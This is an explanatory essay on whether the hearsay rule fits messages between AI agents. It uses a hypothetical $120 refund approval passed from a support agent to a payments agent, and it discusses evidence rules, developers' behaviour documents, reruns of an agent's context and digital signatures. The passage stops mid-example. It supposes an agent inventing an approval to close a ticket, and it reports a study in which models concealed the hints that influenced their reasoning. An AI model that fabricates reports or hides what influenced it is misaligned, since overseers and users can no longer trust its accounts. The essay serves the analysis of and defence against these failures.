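# Where the hearsay analogy fails for messages between AI agents

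## What does the hearsay rule guard against, and why compare agents' messages with it?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers there to prove that the statement is true. Anglo-American courts generally exclude hearsay, mainly because nobody at the hearing can question the person who made the statement. AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a payment system or an email account, raise a similar problem. Companies let these agents hand work to one another, and an agent often has only another agent's message as evidence that a human approved an action. Courts have dealt with second-hand claims for centuries, so evidence law is a natural place to look for guidance, but it was designed for people in courtrooms, and some of it may not apply to agents.

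In an everyday example of hearsay, a van and another vehicle collide at a crossroads. Maria sees it happen and tells her neighbour that evening that the van ran a red light. Maria is absent from the trial, but the neighbour testifies, "Maria told me the van ran the light." Those words are hearsay if the other driver's lawyer offers them to prove that the van ran the light.

Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay for federal courts in the United States. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) prints it with the notes of the Advisory Committee that proposed the rules. A statement is hearsay if the declarant, the person who made it (here Maria), did not do so "while testifying at the current trial or hearing", and a party now offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Because of the second condition, a statement offered for another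 purpose is not hearsay. For example, if the dispute were about whether Maria was conscious after the crash, her remark about the van would show that she was, whether or not the remark was true. The Committee cites a case in which General Motors had cancelled a dealer's franchise. The court admitted customers' letters of complaint to show why the company had acted, and for that purpose it did not matter whether the complaints were justified.

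### Where a witness can go wrong

The Advisory Committee began by noting that any witness can fail in perception, memory or narration. Maria may not have seen the signal properly from where she stood. By evening she may have confused the van with the car behind it. She may also have said "ran the light" of a van that entered on amber. Some writers add sincerity as a fourth, since Maria might be a friend of the other driver. The Committee thought sincerity was merely an aspect of the other three and did not argue further. For AI agents it is probably worth keeping separate, because an honest mix-up and a fabricated approval call for different defences.

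The neighbour may have the same failings, but a lawyer can ask the neighbour in court how noisy the street was and whether Maria named the van or just pointed. These questions can't establish where Maria was standing.

To get reliable testimony, Anglo-American courts require witnesses to testify under oath, in the presence of whoever decides the facts, and subject to cross-examination, or questioning by the opposing side. The Committee called the oath "perhaps less effective than in an earlier time", though it saw no movement to drop it. Testifying in person lets the fact-finder watch how the witness behaves. A person may also find it harder to lie in a solemn room, at the risk of public disgrace, in front of the one whom the lie would hurt. Modern accounts treat cross-examination as the most important of the three conditions. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the classic American treatise on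 evidence, called it the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth. The Committee was more cautious, writing of "the belief, or perhaps hope" that cross-examination exposes errors of perception, memory and narration.

The Committee's notes say that hearsay differs in probative force from other testimony only in that oath, demeanour and cross-examination are missing as aids to judging credibility. On this view, the only problem with second-hand information is that it lacks these tools for finding out whether it is reliable. We can then ask whether any other setting, such as messages between agents, has those tools or substitutes for them.

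### A ban with many exceptions

Under *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011), hearsay is inadmissible unless a federal statute, the evidence rules themselves or another rule of the Supreme Court provides otherwise. There are many exceptions. For instance, courts have long admitted dying declarations and the earlier testimony of witnesses who are no longer available. The Advisory Committee noted that no one advocates excluding all evidence that falls short of the three conditions. It reasoned that much evidence given without them may be better than much that meets them, and that it would be "clear folly" to always refuse imperfect evidence when the alternative is no evidence at all.

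The Committee considered two other designs before it settled on a ban with exceptions. The first would have abolished the rule and admitted all hearsay. The Committee rejected it because statements by people who could not be called to court would have been admitted with no assurance of credibility. The second would have let judges weigh each item of hearsay, setting its force as evidence against the risk of prejudice, the time it would waste and whether better evidence was available. The Committee rejected this too because it would have given judges too much discretion, made rulings hard to predict and complicated trial preparation. It kept the common-law scheme but recorded critics' objections that the scheme is bulky and complex, fails to separate good hearsay from bad realistically, and holds back the growth of the law.

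Given that record, the hearsay rule is not precise enough for engineers to simply copy its results for AI agents. The Committee's objections to case-by-case weighing also have a lot to do with judges and trial lawyers, so they may not apply to a payments system.

### The refund on order 81

Agents pass messages because they divide work. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, which is documentation for software developers, describes a "root" agent that can start a tree of subagents, which share its underlying model and its tools. The agents coordinate by starting one another, sending messages and waiting for results. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that act on a person's behalf. Each has its own computer and works across the apps the user has connected, within limits the user sets. In either arrangement, one agent may be unable to act until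 another sends it information it needs.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that talks to customers and a payments agent that can send money. Any refund above $100 needs the finance manager's approval. After a customer complains about order 81, the support agent messages the payments agent, "the finance manager approved a $120 refund on order 81". The payments agent did not see the manager approve anything. It has a relayed claim, which is a statement by one agent about what someone else said, approved or did. It must decide whether to pay the refund, refuse it or check the claim.

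The Committee's list of failings fits this message rather well:

- Perception: the customer wrote "your manager already okayed this", and the support agent took the sentence for a note from the manager.
- Memory: the manager approved a refund on order 18, and the number changed when software condensed a long conversation into a summary.
- Narration: the manager wrote "fine, if the item came back damaged", and the support agent left out the condition.
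- Sincerity: there was no approval, and a model whose training rewarded closed tickets produced the sentence that would close this one.

Most of the roles match too. The finance manager is the declarant, like Maria. The support agent is the witness who repeats the manager's words, and the payments agent is the fact-finder who must decide whether to believe them. But there is no opposing party to cross-examine the support agent, and no judge to decide whether the payments agent should read the message at all.

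A lawyer would object to treating the manager as the declarant, because the words "I approve" are the approval itself, not a description of one. Words that change rights or permissions by being said fall outside the definition of hearsay. The Advisory Committee called them "verbal acts"; "operative act" is a plainer name. A human clerk who heard the manager say "I approve" could therefore repeat the words in court without a hearsay problem. But the clerk would be testifying under oath and open to questions, and the support agent is doing neither. Its message is itself a statement made outside any hearing, and the payments agent relies on it for its truth. Strictly, then, the support agent is the declarant (if a machine can be one) and its message is the hearsay. Treating the manager as the declarant is still good enough for most purposes. Either way, the payments agent depends on an account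 of the approval that it cannot examine.

Rule 801 also addresses a problem very close to the payments agent's. A party's own statements count against that party, and so do statements by a person the party authorized to speak on the subject. The danger is that a person's claim to be authorized could serve as its own proof. The rule requires the court to consider the statement, but the statement "does not by itself establish the declarant's authority". Applied to the shop, this would mean that the payments agent should consider the support agent's message but not accept it as the sole proof that the support agent is entitled to speak for the finance manager.

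### What developers have published

Two leading AI developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents are relevant to messages between agents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from everyone and everything else in a conversation. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Other AI agents can be non-principals, and so can people who merely take part in the conversation. Documents, search results and tool outputs belong to a further category, "conversational inputs".

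The same roles apply when Claude works with copies of itself. An instance that directs subagents acts as their operator or user, so its instructions carry weight with them. Whatever the subagents send back is a conversational input, and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information, not commands. In the document's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding how to carry out its principals' wishes. Claude should also use judgment about how far to believe an input. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of an unreliable website.

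For order 81, the result depends on which agent started which. If the support agent is a subagent of the payments agent, or an independent agent working alongside it, the message about the finance manager is information to weigh. If the support agent started the payments agent and directs it, then "issue the refund" comes from a principal, which gives the payments agent a reason to comply. The sentence about the finance manager is still a claim about a third person. Askell and colleagues also hold that operators cannot grant users more trust than operators have themselves. By the same logic, a support agent with no power to approve a $120 refund could not create that power by passing on a message.

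Two further passages deal with messages whose stated source may be false. Claude should by default be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If unverified text in the user's part of a conversation purports to come from the operator or Anthropic, Claude would be right to give it no more trust than it gives the user. The exception is text that asks Claude to be more careful, since Claude would accept that request from the user anyway. This suggests a sensible policy for the payments agent. It can stop a payment on an unverified report that the manager has put the refund on hold, but it should not release one on an unverified report that the manager approved the refund.

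The January 2026 text of Claude's constitution has brief passages on subagents and non-principal agents, and Askell and colleagues expect to provide more detailed guidance on settings with several agents. The LessWrong post *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* therefore goes too far in complaining that the constitution does not really consider communication between agents and between models. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so the constitution is much better evidence of what Anthropic wants from the payments agent than of what the agent will do.

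OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the revision organizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The section on that value contains an updated "chain of command", which explains which instructions apply and how a model should resolve conflicts between them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the arrangement: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should shape a model's understanding of what people intend. A report that the finance manager approved a refund seems to be evidence of this kind, since it bears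 on what the manager wants but isn't the manager's own instruction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* against having models choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. That is a fair reason to base an instruction's authority on its source rather than its merits. But relying on the source also makes mistakes about it more serious, because a message wrongly attributed to the manager carries the manager's authority, whatever it contains.

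### How much is a report worth?

In both documents, as under the hearsay rule, a report of an approval is weaker evidence than the approval itself, so the analogy holds on this point. How much weaker can be calculated using the standard measure, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a message is if its claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the support agent reports an approval in 95% of cases where the manager has approved a refund, and in 5% of cases where the manager has not. (These figures are made up for illustration.) The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the odds of approval before the message by this ratio gives the odds after it. If approval was as likely as not, the odds were 1 to 1 before the message and are 19 to 1 after it, which is a probability of 95%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 requests, the 500 with approval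 produce 475 true reports and the 500 without it produce 25 false ones, so 475 of the 500 reports the payments agent receives are right.

The 95% at the end equals the 95% at the start only because the starting odds were even. If the manager approves one request in ten, 1,000 requests yield 95 true reports of approval and 45 false ones, so a report is right about 68% of the time. If the manager approves one in a hundred, the figure drops to about 16%, even though the support agent is just as accurate. When approvals are rare, an agent that reads "the finance manager approved" and considers only its colleague's reliability will overrate the message.

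Reducing false reports raises the ratio far more than reducing missed approvals. If the support agent reported every real approval, the 95% would become 100% and the ratio would rise only from 19 to 20. Halving the false reports, from 5% to 2.5%, would double it to 38. If an entry in the shop's own approval system appeared for 95% of real approvals and, through some fault, for 0.1% of requests that nobody approved, its ratio would be 950, and even odds would become a 99.9% probability of approval. Nearly all the advantage of the direct record over the report comes from the rarity of false entries. In theory, cross-examination and the threat of prosecution for perjury also target false statements, by making them rarer or exposing them.

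Whether 95% is good enough depends on the size of the payment. If one reported approval in twenty is false, paying $120 on each report loses $6 on average, and a check that costs more than $6 is hardly worth making. For a refund of $120,000, the average loss is $6,000, and the check is cheap by comparison. The Committee similarly described its task as a sensible accommodation between the ideal conditions and the harm of going without evidence. This arithmetic doesn't account for the difference between a 95% probability that the manager approved and the manager's approval itself, and a shop may reasonably want a rule that certain payments wait for the approval.

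This calculation depends on the two percentages, and agents differ from human witnesses in ways that could change either of them substantially. It is unclear whether an AI agent can count as a declarant, or whether questioning one exposes its errors. A message between agents can carry a digital signature, a code showing that someone signed it with a particular secret key and that it has not changed since, and perhaps proof of the event it reports. An attacker can invent the finance manager. Ten agents that repeat the approval may be ten copies of one model reading one email. A claim marked "unverified" may lose that mark as it passes through five relays, a version of what lawyers call hearsay within hearsay. The support agent swore no oath and cannot be imprisoned for lying, and the payments agent may send the $120 within seconds, with no judge to exclude the message first.

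## Can an AI agent be a declarant, and can it be cross-examined?

Under the federal rules as written, an AI agent cannot be a declarant. Rule 801(a) defines a statement as a person's oral or written assertion, or a person's conduct if the person intended it as an assertion. Rule 801(b) requires the declarant to be a person too. The support agent is not legally a person, and whether it intends anything is disputed. If the shop went to court over order 81, a clerk might testify that the support agent had reported the manager's approval. The agent's report would probably not count as hearsay, although the same report from an absent human assistant could.

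Courts have reached this result with much simpler machines. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) begins with the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for re-entering the United States illegally. He said officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. An officer typed coordinates from a GPS device into Google Earth, which put a labelled tack on the map north of the border. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the tack was a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. But the court treated it as the product of a mechanical process, more like physical evidence than testimony, so prosecutors only had to show that the tack was what they claimed it was. Other courts have disagreed, and one in Delaware excluded MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay in 2008.

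Some courts and scholars avoid the problem by treating a human behind the machine as the real declarant. Roth disagrees, because a designer or operator may be partly responsible for what a machine reports without being its only source. The approach also works badly for order 81, because neither the engineers who trained the model nor the programmer who connected it to the shop's systems has ever heard of the order. They could testify about how the agent usually behaves, but not about why it reported an approval that afternoon.

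Roth also distinguishes machines that only carry other people's assertions from machines whose own credibility is in question. If the support agent forwards the manager's email unaltered, it is a conduit, and the payments agent needs to establish only whether the email is genuine and what the manager meant. If the support agent writes "the finance manager approved a $120 refund on order 81" in its own words, it is a source, and the payments agent must consider everything that shaped the sentence. Forwarding the original along with the summary is therefore an easy improvement.

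### Why the rule-makers looked to expert evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, has considered AI for three years. In its report of May 17, 2026, it concluded that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

This argument seems backwards, since courts distrust hearsay precisely because they can't question the person who spoke. It makes more sense as a point about remedies. Excluding the neighbour's account gives the lawyer a reason to call Maria, but there is nobody to call if the court excludes a program's output. However, the hearsay rule also covers declarants who have died, and deals with them through exceptions, so the lack of a witness to question can't be enough to put something outside the rule.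 In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with the statements of absent declarants as information whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose.

The Committee thought that AI output was more like the opinion of an expert witness. Under Rule 702, a party who calls an expert must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The Committee drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from avoiding this test by offering a program's output through someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the program works. The original draft, which the legal news service Law360 quoted, applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, and exempted basic scientific instruments.

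The Committee released the draft for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commenters wanted to wait for AI to develop further, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using such evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* described her recommendations as especially influential.

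At its May 7, 2026 meeting, the Committee favoured a narrower draft that refers to "artificial intelligence". The party offering the output would have to show that the output will help the fact-finder and meet the three tests of facts, methods and application. That party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The opposing party would get advance notice.

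No version is close to taking effect, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The Committee decided against a second round of comment and planned to put the draft before technology experts in the autumn. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the Committee met again in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice, an advocacy group, had described the October event in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a chance to ask whether the AI drafts are necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

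Even if the Committee revives Rule 707, the rule probably won't cover the support agent's message. It applies only to output that would be expert testimony if a human gave it, such as a judgment that two works of art are similar. Reporting that "the finance manager approved a refund" takes no expertise. A court could therefore find that the message is neither hearsay, because no person made it, nor expert opinion.

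### Bellin's case for calling it hearsay

In an article forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the abstract. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No evidence rule squarely prevents this testimony, although the officer generally could not repeat the same conclusion from another person. Bellin points out that the hearsay framework already handles "the most complex machines of all", meaning other people. He thinks it would also sort admissible AI statements from inadmissible ones surprisingly well.

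Many exceptions to the hearsay rule are hard to apply to AI systems because they depend on human psychology. Courts admit an excited utterance because a startled person has little chance to invent a story. Haub Advocacy, a law school blog, objects that AI systems don't get startled, and dying declarations raise the same problem. Other exceptions depend on a reliable process. Courts accept a shop's receipt without calling the cashier because a regular business process produced it. An exception of this kind could cover an AI system far more easily than one based on shock or fear of death.

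The evidence scholars Cheng and Nunn describe a weakness in that exception in Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019). Once a court accepts a business record, the other side never gets an equivalent of cross-examination. Cheng also argues that when a laboratory treats every sample alike, summoning the individual analyst achieves little, because the laboratory's procedures are what matter. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to Cheng and Nunn, supports their proposal to let opponents scrutinize a standardized process directly, but doubts that people and processes can be separated so neatly. AI agents are a good example of the overlap, because one model handles every ticket in the shop, as a laboratory handles samples, but the text it receives differs with each ticket.

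Bellin's proposal is the better starting point for relayed claims because it covers the payments agent's problem, a second-hand report from a source the agent can't inspect. The Committee's tests are more useful for deciding what would make such a report acceptable. Neither proposal requires believing that an AI agent is a person.

Roth would not extend the hearsay ban to machines. She argues that the rule is too closely tied to the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination to adapt easily, and that it is already unpopular for excluding so much relevant evidence. She also argues that people adopted machine evidence largely because human witnesses are unreliable. She starts instead from the ways a machine can mislead, which she calls "black box dangers", and looks for safeguards against each.

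According to Roth, a machine can produce a falsehood by design, whether the design comes from human programming or machine learning. It can also give imprecise or ambiguous output, or analyse an event wrongly. These dangers roughly match the failings of sincerity, narration and perception in the refund example. Roth wrote in 2017 that machines don't suffer memory loss, but an agent that works from a faulty summary comes close to it.

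Her safeguards include access to the machine before trial, so that the opposing side can run it with different inputs, "much like posing hypotheticals to human experts". Welton (2024) goes further and argues that working out how a defendant would confront a machine rebuts the judicial view that this is impossible or impractical. Both proposals predate most of today's agents, which are easier to test this way than a breath-alcohol machine.

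### Rerunning the support agent

Someone who doubts the message about order 81 can ask the support agent a follow-up question. They can also compare the message with the agent's logs, which may show that the agent never opened the approval system or received anything from the manager. How far to trust a log depends partly on who wrote it. The most powerful option, which has no human equivalent, is for an engineer to restore the agent to the moment before it wrote the message, change one fact, and see whether it still reports an approval.

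This is possible because a language model generally has no memory of a case apart from the text it receives, which is called its context. For the support agent, the context includes the shop's instructions, the customer's messages, the results of any lookups, and any summary of earlier conversation. Suppose that the customer had written "your manager already okayed this", and the engineer suspects that this sentence produced the report. A rerun would go as follows:

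1. The engineer retrieves the saved context as it stood just before the message, and notes the exact version of the model and its settings.
2. The engineer disconnects the live tools and supplies recorded results in their place, so that the test can't trigger a real refund.
3. The agent runs 100 times from the unchanged context, and the engineer counts how often it reports that the manager approved.
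4. The engineer deletes the customer's sentence, leaves everything else alone, and runs the agent another 100 times.
5. As a control, the engineer restores that sentence, deletes a harmless one of similar length, and runs the agent 100 times more.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Context given to the agent | Reports of approval in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 |
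| Customer's sentence about the manager deleted | 4 |
| Harmless sentence deleted | 91 |

Going by these figures, the customer's sentence caused nearly all the reports, and deleting an arbitrary sentence doesn't have the same effect. The payments agent should therefore give the message no more weight than the customer's own word. If the reports had stayed near 92 without the customer's sentence, and had disappeared only when the engineer deleted an entry from the shop's approval system, the message would deserve about as much weight as that entry.

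A lawyer can't do this with Maria. If her friend was driving the other car, the lawyer may want to know what she would have said about the van if the driver had been a stranger. The lawyer can only ask her, and she may not know. Questioning can also change what a witness remembers, so earlier questions can affect her later answers. The engineer can avoid this by putting each question to a fresh copy of the agent that hasn't seen the other questions.

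The same method works for other failings. To test for a memory error, the engineer replaces the condensed summary with the full conversation and checks whether the refund is now for order 18. For a narration error, it may be enough to ask a copy of the agent to quote the manager's exact words and compare the quotation with the saved context. Sincerity is harder to test, but the engineer could remove all evidence of approval and vary only whether reporting approval would close the ticket. If the agent made false reports mainly when they would close the ticket, that would suggest it was making them to finish the job.

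Rerunning many past cases can also supply the two percentages behind the likelihood ratio. The engineer needs some requests that the manager is known to have approved and some that the manager is known not to have approved. Rare errors take many runs to rule out. If the agent makes no false reports in 300 unapproved cases, its rate of false reports could still be around 1%, because an agent with that rate would get through 300 cases without a false report about 5% of the time. Supporting a rate as low as 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 unapproved cases with no false reports. The cases must also resemble the ones the agent will meet, which is hard to guarantee if someone is trying to deceive it.

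### Where reruns go wrong

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two runs from the same context can differ. If the support agent reported an approval half the time whatever the customer wrote, a quarter of tests using a single pair of runs would show a report before the deletion and none after it, making the deletion look decisive when it had no effect. Even with 100 runs on each side, chance can easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points, though a fall from 92 to 4 is well beyond that. Setting the randomness to zero helps, but a hosted model's output may still vary slightly depending on how the server groups its work.

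An incomplete context is a more serious problem because extra runs don't fix it. If the agent read a web page that has since changed, or received instructions that the software never saved, the rerun tests it in a different situation. Under the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' note to Rule 707, courts would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that wants to be able to examine its agents later therefore has to save their contexts.

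The model can change too. If the developer has replaced the version that wrote the message, a rerun on its successor tests a related but different model. The successor may read the customer's sentence correctly and report no approval, which would reveal little about why the earlier version misread it.

Asking the agent to explain itself avoids these difficulties, but its explanation may leave out what actually influenced it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked its written reasoning for an acknowledgement that it had used the hint. On average, they found one 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and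 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. They also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The study also examined reasoning written before the answer, and an explanation given afterwards under questioning could be better or worse. The result still matters for order 81 if the support agent explains its message without mentioning the customer's sentence. An agent that mentions a real influence only 25% of the time would omit the sentence 75% of the time when the sentence had influenced its message, and we can assume it would always omit it otherwise. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which lowers an even chance that the sentence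 was to blame only to about 43%. An explanation that admits the influence is much more informative.

The researchers detected the hints' influence by comparing runs with and without them, essentially the same method as in the refund example. So the Committee's premise is weakest where agents differ most from human witnesses. Agents can answer questions, but changing what they read and watching what they do gives better evidence of what influenced them.

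### What the cross-examiner still has

A rerun from a complete context is probably better than cross-examination for errors of perception and memory, because it can isolate the words that misled the agent, while a lawyer has to infer what misled Maria from her answers. It handles errors of narration about as well, provided the context includes the manager's original words. It helps less with sincerity, because it can show that false reports become more common when they close tickets, but not whether anything in the agent corresponds to an intention to deceive.

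None of this shows whether the finance manager approved the payment. If the context contained a forged email from the manager, the support agent would report an approval in all 100 runs, and each report would accurately describe the forged email. Agreement among copies has the same weakness. A cross-examiner who had the manager in court could ask whether the manager sent the email. The shop can ask too, and for a large payment one phone call may be more useful than any number of reruns.

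Cross-examination is also questioning by an opponent, who has a reason to look for weaknesses. The company that runs the support agent may have little interest in finding that its messages are unreliable, and an outside company whose payments agent relies on them may have no access to the saved context. Under the Committee's note, courts would consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators could get access to the system. Without that access, the other side can only question the agent, which is the weakest form of examination available.

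A witness who expects hard questions may also be more careful before giving evidence. The prospect of a rerun could make an agent more careful only if its developer uses the results to correct it. At 300 runs, the full test is too slow and expensive for most $120 refunds. A shop would get more from the test by running it on the support agent before deployment, then saving contexts so that the shop can investigate payments that go wrong.

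## What does a digital signature settle about an approval?

A rerun can show why the support agent reported an approval, but not whether the finance manager gave one. The shop could get closer to an answer if the manager approved refunds in a form that the payments agent's software can check, usually with a digital signature. Unlike an ink signature, a digital signature stops matching the text when anyone changes a character of it. If Maria had written her neighbour a signed letter, her signature would have looked the same after somebody changed "van" to "car".

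### How signing works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets the methods that US federal agencies use, and NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves three of them. All three use a pair of mathematically related keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone can use the public key to check the result. For order 81, the steps would be:

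1. The manager's device generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The shop records the public key next to the manager's name.
2. The manager writes the approval: "I approve a $120 refund on order 81."
3. Software on the device runs the text through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, the digest. Even a small change to the text produces a different digest.
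4. The device computes the signature from the digest and the private key.
5. The text and the signature travel together to the payments agent. The support agent can carry them.
6. The payments agent's software computes a digest of the text it received, and uses the manager's public key to test whether the signature fits that digest.

RSA, the oldest of the three methods, can be shown with small numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key is 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is 33 with the exponent 7. (These exponents work together because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.) Suppose the digest of the approval is 4. The device signs it by raising 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and dividing by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The payments agent's software checks the signature by cubing 16, which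 gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the digest. If somebody had changed order 81 to order 18 and the new text had a digest of 5, the signature would still give 4, and the check would fail.

A forger could break this example by trying every number up to 33. NIST requires the product of the primes to be at least 2,048 bits long (more than 600 decimal digits). No publicly known method can find the primes behind a well-chosen number of that size in a practical amount of time. Real RSA signatures also add padding to the digest before the arithmetic.

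The weak point is usually the link between the key and the person. In NIST's example, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States, and the signature would pass the mathematical check. The payments agent therefore needs to get the manager's public key from a source it already trusts, such as the shop's own directory or a certificate from an authority that has checked the manager's identity, and can't accept a key that arrives with the message.

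Someone also has to make sure that only the manager can use the manager's private key. If the IT department generates the manager's keys, the shop is trusting the department not to sign as the manager. If the support agent can use the manager's key, the signature shows only that the support agent or the manager signed, which gives the payments agent little more evidence of the manager's approval than it would have without a signature.

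According to NIST, a failed signature check allows no inference about whether the data is correct. An email program may have changed a line break in a genuine approval, so the payments agent should withhold the money and ask for a fresh copy before it accuses anyone of forgery.

### What the signed text has to include

A signature protects only the text that the signer's software fed into it. If the manager signs the single word "Approved", an attacker can attach the word and its signature to any order in the shop. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, require a valid proof of approval to cover the claim, the requested action, the object it concerns, that object's state and version, the period of validity and the scope. For a refund, the list might look like this:

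| Field in the signed text | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action: refund | Someone uses the approval for a store credit or a replacement order |
| Amount: 120 US dollars | Someone raises it to $1,200 |
| Order: 81 | A summary or an attacker moves the approval to order 18 |
| Recipient: the card that paid | The money goes to another account |
| Condition: item returned damaged | An agent leaves the condition out |
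| Expiry: Friday, 5 p.m. | An agent uses the approval months later |
| Serial number | An agent uses the same approval twice |

The payments software then has to compare each field with the payment the agent requests. A form with fixed fields makes this simple. If the manager signs "fine, if the item came back damaged", the signature can show that the sentence hasn't been changed, but a model still has to work out which item and how much money the manager meant.

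The manager's screen also has to show what the device is signing. If the screen shows order 18 while the software signs a text about order 81, the signature on that text will be valid even though the manager meant to approve order 18.

### Four separate questions

Suppose the message about order 81 arrives with a signature that passes the check. The payments agent still has four questions to consider:

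- **Who signed it?** The signature identifies a key. It identifies the manager only if the shop's record of keys is right and nobody else can use that one.
- **Has the text changed?** The signature answers this directly for every field inside the signed text.
- **Did the signer have authority?** An intern's signature passes the mathematical check as easily as the finance manager's.
- **Is the statement true?** A warehouse worker can sign "the item came back damaged" without opening the box.

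Security guidance usually separates verifying an agent's identity, deciding what it may do, and making sure that messages don't change on the way. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* repeats a consultancy's list of principles for communication between agents, with a separate entry for each. The other entries are encryption, audit logs and assuming no trust by default. No entry covers whether a message is true, so a company could follow the whole list and still pay on a false claim.

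### Authentication and hearsay in court

Evidence law makes the same separation. The federal rules cover authentication, which means showing that an item is genuine, in their own part, the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011). Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party offering it claims. If Maria had written a letter about the crash, a relative who knew her handwriting could authenticate it, but the letter would still be hearsay if a party offered it to prove that the van ran the red light.

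Rules 902(13) and 902(14), which took effect in December 2017, apply this to electronic evidence by letting a party authenticate it with a written certification from a qualified person instead of a live witness. The committee notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* justify the change on the ground that parties were paying for witnesses to authenticate records, only for the other side to concede the point or leave the testimony unchallenged.

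Rule 902(14) covers copied data. According to the notes, people ordinarily authenticate such data by its hash value, which is the same kind of number as the digest in a signature. An original and a copy with the same hash value are very unlikely to differ. A hash value alone doesn't identify who made the file, since anyone can compute one. A digital signature links the file to its maker by using a private key.

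According to the notes, a certification settles only authenticity, and the opponent can still object that the contents are hearsay. If someone certifies a spreadsheet, for instance, that "establishes only that the output came from the computer", and the opponent may argue that the figures are unreliable. Likewise, if someone certifies a copy of a hard drive, the defendant can still dispute who put the information on the drive. A party also cannot use the certification to satisfy the business records exception, which has its own conditions.

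For order 81, a certified copy of the support agent's messages would therefore show only that the agent sent the sentence about the manager. An engineer who treats "signed" as "true" makes a mistake that the evidence rules specifically guard against. The hearsay analogy is useful to engineers on this point, even when messages are signed.

### "I approve" and "the manager approved"

A signature settles much more when the signed words are an operative act, meaning that they themselves give the approval. The payments agent may then not need anybody's account of it. A 1999 bank robbery case shows how courts distinguish operative words from hearsay. James Dodd robbed the bank and Darwin Montana drove the getaway car. Dodd testified in Montana's favour, and a deputy marshal then overheard him telling Montana to pass on a message to Montana's father that the testimony was "going to be $10,000".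 Montana argued that the marshal's account was hearsay.

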